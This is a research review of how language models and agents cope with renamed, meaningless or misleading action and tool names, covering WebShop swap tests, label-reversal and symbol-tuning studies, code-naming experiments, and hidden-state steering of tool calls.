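Tajdini and colleagues ran the clearest conflict test on a trained agent. They swapped WebShop's two action names, so that `search` followed links and `click` ran queries. The 7-billion-parameter AgentLM scored zero, both before and after the robustness training that had restored most of its score when the actions were named `find` and `press`. That training used neutral names, which never contradict their descriptions, and it made the agent nearly invariant to new names without making it sensitive to a changed meaning.

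A score of zero may overstate the problem. Every purchase starts with a query, so an agent that keeps writing `search` for its first step fails every task, even if it could have completed the later steps. The usual WebShop prompt also describes the actions in so little detail that an agent has little besides their names to indicate what they do.

Newer models can do much better when the descriptions are clear. In Tajdini and colleagues' questions with stated costs and speeds, the familiar name is misleading. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 63.7% on the original questions to 24.2% on these. Qwen3.5-4B, only slightly larger, fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. It reasoned before answering and used its built-in format for tool calls, and either could have contributed to the difference.

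Researchers studied such conflicts in language models before most of the work on agents. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used the programming language Python, where `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it. A single line can exchange them:

`len, print = print, len`

From then on, a programmer who wants to display the length of `x` must write `len(print(x))`. The researchers put a line like this before each of 1,000 functions from public code, then compared the probability a model gave to the original code with the probability it gave to a correctly swapped version. Every model gave the original code, which was now wrong, the higher probability every time. In two model families, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, this bias was stronger in larger models.

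The researchers also showed chat models both versions of the code and asked them to pick the correct one. Anthropic's models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4%. Relying on the names' usual meanings is not justified here, because Python executes the line that swaps them and that line is unambiguous.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that larger models were better at adopting new meanings for labels. The models had to classify short texts, for example as positive or negative, after reading 16 examples of each class. The researchers then reversed all the labels in the examples but kept the usual labels for scoring, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. Small models hardly changed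 their answers. Size helped here and not in Python, perhaps partly because the prompt contained many examples of the new meaning instead of one line of code.

The researchers also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at learning these labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest model, but worse at following reversed labels, which required overriding the words' familiar meanings.

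Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to repair this in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned PaLM models on 22 datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by symbols drawn at random from about 30,000, so the models could do the tasks only by learning from the examples in the prompt. Afterwards the models followed reversed labels 26.5 to 34 percentage points more often, although they had not been trained on any, but on average they were still not significantly better than guessing. Function masking applies the same idea to tools, and the swapped WebShop result suggests that there too, practice with meaningless names only partly prepares a model for misleading ones.

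Recent results are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models matched reversed labels in about half of their answers on two collections of film reviews, which is what guessing would give. It also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this measure counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it would be zero for any model. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), researchers told a model that "letter" means "mouse" and had it complete the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, and that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%.

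Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small open models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. The task was to predict the output of 20 short programs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and the two strongest models:

| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
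| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

Meaningless names barely changed the two models' scores, but misleading names lowered them by 11 to 12 points. A test with only meaningless names would have missed this drop. Le and colleagues conclude that experienced programmers rely less on names. That would explain why misleading names didn't lower the programmers' score, but not why it rose by 15 points. The group was probably small, so the rise may be due to chance.

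A wrong name does not always indicate a misunderstanding. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to restore scrambled programs with misleading names to readable code. In 15 of 17 runs on a physics simulation, the model kept wrong names in the code but described the operation correctly in its comments. For example, it named a variable `attraction` but described it in a comment as the strength of repulsion. Asking it to check the names against the mathematics made no difference in 12 runs. Asking it to write a fresh version of the program reduced the share of runs with wrong names from all to one in five. The model may have taken "restore" to mean keeping the names it found.

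This is a small study by one author, who also scored the comments without blinding. It still shows why the name a model writes is imperfect evidence of what it understands. A badly named variable doesn't change how a program runs, but an agent that writes the wrong action name does the wrong thing or nothing.

### How much to require

By a purely behavioural standard, an agent understands its actions if it would choose the right one under every possible interface. It is hard to see what else a user could want, and people judge technicians by the same standard. But nobody can test every interface, and an agent can pass a finite set of tests with a rule that covers only those tests. Qwen3-4B seemed to do this when it improved on the interface changes it had practised but not on two similar ones.

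A stricter standard also requires the right internal mechanism, for example one that finds the action that fits and then looks up its current name. Knowing the mechanism would help to predict behaviour under untested interfaces. But it is not obvious which mechanisms to accept. Names are evidence of what an action does, so a mechanism can reasonably use them, but it is faulty if clear descriptions and repeated errors cannot outweigh the name.

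The third option, treating understanding as a matter of degree, fits the results best. SmolLM3 kept 98% of its accuracy with meaningless names and 76% with misleading ones, and calling it either competent or incompetent would lose that information. But the grade depends on the choice of tests. An average over the original, renamed and swapped stores would give the retrained AgentLM a respectable score and hide its complete failure in the swapped store. Invariance and sensitivity therefore need separate scores, preferably for each action.

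### Looking inside the model

Researchers have begun to study how models represent and choose tools. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* uses the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that a model computes at each position in a text. The researchers recorded this state just before the model named a tool and averaged it over two or three requests for the same tool. If $\bar h_a$ and $\bar h_b$ are the averages for tools $a$ and $b$, they changed the state $h$ for a new request to

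$$h + 0.7\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a)$$

In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call from $a$ to $b$ for 56% to 78% of the pairs among 15 tools. Without the change, the models named $b$ in at most 1% of cases.

The change could work merely by making the name of tool $b$ more probable. This seems to be what happened at the last layer, where the effect nearly vanished when the researchers removed the part of the change that directly favours the name. In the middle layers, 92% to 100% of the switches remained after they removed the parts that favour any of the tools' names. Part of the choice was therefore made before the models turned it into a word.

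It is harder to say whether that earlier state represents what a tool does. In Qwen3 4B, the averages for `search_web` and `lookup_online` were almost identical (a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction), although the two names share no words. For the weather and stock-price tools, the similarity was 0.78. The averages may represent the tools' meaning, or they may reflect only the topic of the requests, since people ask for the two search tools in much the same way. A program given only the request could identify the right tool about as well.

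The researchers also shuffled readable names among the tools but kept the descriptions, so a weather tool might have a music tool's name. In five of seven models, steering towards a tool produced its listed name, not the name a reader would expect. These five models seem to have connected the tool with its current name, as sensitivity requires. The evidence is weaker if the researchers steered at the last layer, where the hidden state may contain little more than the word the model is about to write.

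Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied the earlier decision of whether to call a tool at all. They gave Qwen3-8B pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". The model called a tool for the first kind of request and answered in text for the second. The researchers then computed the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two kinds at one layer. Adding this difference made the model call a tool for every request of the second kind, and subtracting it stopped every call for the first. The same difference, adjusted in strength, also worked for web searches, database queries and email.

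Much of the model's tendency to call a tool came from the prompt's format. When Gong and colleagues gave it only the template for writing a call, it began a call almost every time for both types of request. The tool's schema made the decision depend on what the user wanted. So an ordinary model can make correct decisions that rest partly on a format cue, and a test that changes only names would not reveal this.

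These methods could help explain why agents fail after tools are renamed. Researchers could record the hidden states for each tool before and after trajectory-SFT, then rename the tools. If a trained agent writes `click` while its middle layers still represent following a link, it has chosen the right action and its only error is using the old name. If the middle layers no longer distinguish the actions under the new names, the problem begins earlier, and teaching the agent to copy names from the prompt would not be enough. The methods are not yet reliable in long tasks. On 20 airline customer-service tasks, replacing the models' own calls with the tool that the hidden state indicated changed success by between −30 and +5 points.
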